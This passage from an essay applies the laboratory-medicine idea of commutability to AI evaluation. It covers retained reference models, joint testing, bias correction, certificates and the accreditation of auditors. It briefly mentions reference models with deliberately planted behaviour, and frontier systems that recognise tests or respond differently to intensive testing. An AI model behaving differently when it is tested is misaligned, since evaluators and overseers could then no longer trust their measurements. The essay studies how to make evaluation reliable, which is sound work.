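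The results of two Roche tests also suggest that something went wrong in the recalibration itself. Before recalibration, the tests read 151% and 134% above the target, within about 8% of each other. Afterwards, one read 28% low and the other 28% high. The team's formula for the commutability limit gives about 5%, so a material that passed on both tests should have moved their results apart by no more than about 10%. Dilution errors or a badly fitting calibration curve could explain the rest of the gap, and a recalibration on paper would have avoided both.

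The AI counterpart of a serum pool is an earlier frontier model that evaluators keep testing after newer models replace it. Nobody planted its behaviour, so it lacks the marks that narrow training leaves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes a similar practice, in which the institute periodically runs its tests on publicly available systems to provide baselines for new ones.

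Pooling serum from many donors averages out their peculiarities, which a single retained model cannot do. Evaluators cannot mix models, but they can average the gap between two procedures over several of them. In the worked example with eight frontier systems, the gaps had a standard deviation of 2.45 points. The average over four retained models would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points.

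Retained models also lack a known answer, which was the main attraction of a reference model. Lyle and colleagues had the same problem and used the average of three procedures as their target. AI evaluators could similarly agree on a consensus score, but it would be wrong if they all missed the same capability. Retained models also become outdated. One that led the field two years ago may now score below the whole panel, and its developer may have little reason to keep it running with unchanged settings for outsiders to test.

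### Several evaluators on one new system

Two evaluators who test the same new frontier system can compare their results on it directly, without a reference model. In the earlier example, a joint test of the strongest frontier system would have given 40 for team A and 80 for team B, and the teams would have seen in A's logs that runs stopped at the 50-action limit. Without such evidence, a joint test can show that two teams disagree but not which one is right. It also can't reveal an error that both teams make.

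The AI Security Institute estimated that its lightest tier of automated tests would take one to two weeks, including quality assurance and reporting, and its most intensive tier several weeks. Two teams can work in parallel, but the developer must give each team access and technical support. Precise comparisons also require many runs. If a system has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and each team runs every task once, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 7 points. Reducing that to 1.5 points would take about 21 runs of every task by each team.

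By 2024 the institute had begun joint testing with its American counterpart. It now coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which could organise such tests among its ten members. If the members agree on prompts, budgets and graders beforehand, they learn how consistently different teams carry out one procedure. They can learn how their own procedures relate only if each team first tests the system in its usual way and reports that score separately. Every system tested this way also becomes part of the panel for later commutability studies.

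### Correcting for a known error

*IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Correction of Bias Caused by Noncommutability* (Miller, Budd and colleagues, 2020) explains how a manufacturer can keep using a noncommutable material by correcting for d_RM when it calibrates its own procedure.

Reference model 1 in the worked example can serve as an illustration. Evaluator B scored it 1 point higher than A did, but scored frontier systems 7.5 points higher on average, so d_RM was −6.5. On the day of the study the correction is worthless, because the evaluators have just measured the frontier gap directly. It becomes useful later. Suppose B moves to new servers and wants to know whether its scores still relate to A's as before. Both evaluators run model 1 again, and B is now 3 points higher. The estimated frontier gap is then

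3 − (−6.5) = 9.5 points

To match A, B should now subtract 9.5 points from its scores instead of 7.5, and nobody has had to retest eight frontier systems.

This estimate combines three errors: 0.87 points from the panel's average and 0.8 from each of the two measurements of model 1. Together they give a standard error of 1.43 points, or an expanded uncertainty of about 2.9, which is nearly as large as the limit of 3. If more runs halved the error in both measurements of model 1, the expanded uncertainty would fall to about 2.1. In *Clinical Chemistry*'s podcast about the recommendations (2020), Lindsey Mackay of Australia's National Measurement Institute stressed that the error being corrected may be large, but the manufacturer must know its size precisely enough for the corrected procedure to be fit for purpose.

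The bias that the correction removes must also stay constant. A move to new servers might shift all scores by the same amount, which would leave the bias unchanged. But suppose B adds a web browser to its scaffold, which frontier systems use well and model 1 never uses. B's gap on model 1 stays at 1 point, so the correction still gives 7.5, while the true gap on frontier systems may have grown to 12. Miller and colleagues require a stable material and no substantive changes in the procedures, and they want manufacturers to recheck both periodically. They have also warned, in a passage that *Calibration* quotes, that a manufacturer must carefully assess even a new supplier of raw materials. AI evaluators would have to assess a new company hosting the model just as carefully.

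A stored reference model is stable, and evaluators can keep their procedures fixed if they accept that the procedures will become dated. But frontier systems will keep changing. If the next generation gains an average of 12 points from B's scaffold, the old correction will be wrong even though the reference model and the procedures are the same.

### Retesting with a smaller study

When stocks of a commutable material run low, its producer can compare the new batch with the old one instead of repeating a full study. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch of a secondary calibrator* (2025) describes a design for this comparison. Each procedure measures the two batches alternately, preferably in a single run, so that any drift affects both. The same run includes at least three clinical samples spread throughout, typically two from single donors and one pool.

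For each pair of procedures, the analyst subtracts the gap between them on the old batch from the gap on the new one. The new batch passes if the whole uncertainty interval for the result lies within the commutability limit, C. The table shows how many measurements of each batch are needed for a good chance of passing a new batch that is truly equivalent. The counts are for the most precise procedure, and less precise ones need more.

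| Standard deviation of one measurement | 80% chance | 90% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of C | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Equal to C | 35 | 44 | 53 |

The clinical samples need only five to ten repeats each, because they serve as an alarm. If the new batch differs from one of them by clearly more than the limit, the producer has to investigate. The old batch may have deteriorated, for example, or the clinical sample may contain something unusual.

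Producers can use the shortcut only if the old batch passed a full study and has stayed stable since, the procedures are essentially unchanged, and they make the new batch in the same way, with a similar amount of the measurand. A producer who replaces a batch because it seems unstable needs a full study. Producers also must not compare each batch only with the one before it. With a limit of 3 points, three replacements that each drift by 2 points in the same direction could all pass, although the last would be 6 points from the original.

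The closest AI counterpart to a new batch of serum is a rebuilt reference model, such as one whose makers have moved the same planted behaviour to a newer base model. That is a bigger change, and the makers would have to argue that it doesn't matter. If C is 3 points and a single run of the test has a standard deviation of 3, two evaluators would each need 35 runs on the old model and 35 on the new one, or 140 in all. Runs on small models are fairly cheap, and the evaluators would need only three frontier systems instead of the 17 or 20 in the earlier calculation.

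A new generation of frontier systems is a different case, because the population has changed and the reference model has not. The alarm is too insensitive for this case. With five runs per frontier system and 35 of the reference model, it would go off only if the difference reached about 7.7 points. That is acceptable for blood tests, but AI evaluators should keep the old verdict only if the new systems' average gap is clearly within the limit. Showing this would take many more runs on the expensive systems, and more than three systems if the gaps vary as much as in the worked example.

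The shortcut that Miller and colleagues recommend for adding a measurement procedure is easier to adapt to AI evaluation. An evaluator who joins later could run the panel and the reference model alongside only one established evaluator, provided the reference model had shown negligible error with the established evaluator's procedure.

### Certificates with limits

None of these shortcuts works unless someone has recorded what the original verdict covered. Vierbaum and colleagues complain that suppliers increasingly declare control materials commutable without giving details of the study. A useful certificate for model 3, which passed in the worked example, might read like this:

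| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Measurand | Share of the 100 tasks that a skilled user could get the system to solve for 1,000 dollars |
| Procedures | A and B, with version numbers for tasks, scaffold and grader, and the compute budget |
| Panel | Names of the eight frontier systems, dates of testing and range of scores |
| Result | d_RM of 0 ± 2.4 points, against a limit of 3 |
| Expiry | When either procedure changes, or a new system's gap falls outside 1.4 to 13.6 points |

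The expiry entry would be unusual on a certificate for blood, but proposals for auditing AI companies offer a precedent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one fails, since a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Writing a certificate takes almost no work once the study exists, but checking that it is still valid takes a lot, because someone has to test each new system with both procedures.

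### Comparing users of the same procedure

Organisers of proficiency tests often have to use materials that they know or suspect to be noncommutable. Vierbaum and colleagues explain that a provider with many schemes cannot afford to test every batch, and that severely ill patients cannot donate enough blood for hundreds of laboratories. If the material may be noncommutable, the organiser should compare each laboratory only with others that use the same procedure, because the material should affect all their results in the same way.

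Suppose five teams run procedure A on a noncommutable reference model and report 61, 59, 60, 62 and 41. The fifth team has probably made a mistake, such as using an old version of the tasks. The organiser can conclude this without knowing how procedure A relates to other procedures or whether it measures frontier systems well. But if all five teams used the same budget and it was too small for frontier systems, the comparison would not reveal the problem.

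Even this limited comparison can mislead. According to *External quality control in laboratory medicine. Progresses and future*, laboratories using different lots of the same reagent may disagree on a noncommutable control but agree on patient samples. AI teams could have the same problem with the software that runs the model. The International Network warns that evaluators who host a model themselves are particularly at risk of degrading it, for instance by misconfiguring the chat format. Teams would typically host a small reference model but access a frontier system through its developer. The fifth team's low score might therefore come from a hosting mistake that has no effect on its frontier results.

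The groups are also small. A popular blood test has many users, but few AI evaluators run exactly the same procedure, and those who adapt the scaffold to each system may have no peers at all. If five teams' scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, their average has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the organiser can detect only fairly large mistakes.

A commutable material would allow comparisons across procedures. *Recommendations for setting a criterion and assessing commutability of sample materials* (Sandberg, Fauskanger and colleagues, 2023) keeps the prediction interval as the test for commutability, but first requires that the two procedures not differ too much in what they respond to besides the quantity being measured, because such differences also widen the interval.

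### What AI evaluators do now

AI evaluators do little of this systematically. In its 2024 paper, the AI Security Institute said it was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be available earlier than the final model and similar enough to it. This would relieve the time pressure before a release. The institute left open how to define similarity and how to validate the results.

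Commutability suggests counting an early version of a system as similar enough to the final one if the gap between its scores on two tests carries over to within a limit fixed in advance. Suppose the early version scores 50 on a quick automated test and 62 on a slow, intensive one, and the final version scores 54 on the quick test. If the 12-point gap carries over, the final version would score 66 on the slow test, and the evaluator can skip that test. Evaluators could check whether gaps carry over by running both tests on early and final versions of past systems. The same data would help with another question the institute raised, how far quick tests can replace slow ones. However, the final stage of training might change how a system responds to intensive testing without changing its quick score.

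The International Network's best-practice document, published in July 2026, builds on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-2), from which it takes the principles of comparability, realism and cost control. It recommends that evaluators try a few items before the main run, much as a laboratory tests a control sample, and check that the results are broadly consistent with the developer's scores or other published ones. This can catch a badly configured model. But the developer may have used a different procedure, so a discrepancy could come from a mistake or just from the difference in procedure, and agreement could be luck.

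Another recommendation makes precise comparisons harder. To avoid overstating a model's ability, evaluators should develop their prompts on one part of a benchmark and report results only on the rest, typically 20 to 30% of the items. This is sound practice, but it would leave only 20 to 30 of the 100 tasks in the worked example for reporting results. At a score near 50%, the standard error of a single run would be 9 to 11 points. Repeated runs would reduce the random error, but the score would still depend on so few tasks.

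The Network's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* covers existing automated evaluations, most of them tests of capability. It leaves out agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and propensity evaluations, which measure how a model tends to behave. Scaffolds and test recognition matter most in these two areas, so a reference model is most likely to mislead there. For agentic evaluations, the Network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other guidance on scaffolds, reliability and isolated test environments. Its members had earlier agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as models, but the document lists how to do so as unresolved.

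### What a pass could license

Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to run particular tests. Brundage and colleagues call for credible oversight of AI auditors, and a reference model with a known answer would be an obvious exam for accrediting them. A team that passes has shown it can set up a procedure, run it, grade the results and report them correctly. If the model is noncommutable, as it was for team A, passing is not evidence that the team's results on new frontier systems are accurate.

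A supporter of such exams could reply that basic competence is worth checking anyway. A team that can't find an obvious planted behaviour, or that misreads its own logs, shouldn't be testing frontier systems. Suppose 80% of teams are competent, and that 95% of competent teams pass the exam, compared with 40% of the others. A team that passes then has about a 90% chance of being competent, and a team that fails has a 25% chance. The exam is therefore useful to an accreditor even if the reference model resembles no frontier system.

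The reply is right about competence if the exam is fair. A noncommutable model can make good teams fail, as the inspector's material did with an accurate blood analyser, so the pass mark should be based on the results of other users of the same procedure. Teams may also take more care with an exam than with routine work, and a small reference model would be hard to disguise as a frontier system.

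The main danger is that people may misread the result. A developer could present an accredited evaluator's report as proof that a system is safe, although the AI Security Institute judged in 2024 that the science was not mature enough for independent evaluations to certify that. Accreditation should therefore name the procedure and its version, as a certificate for a material does. An accreditor that also wants to vouch for a team's results on new systems needs evidence from such systems. It could, for example, require each team to take part in an annual joint test of a current frontier system and publish its score beside the others.
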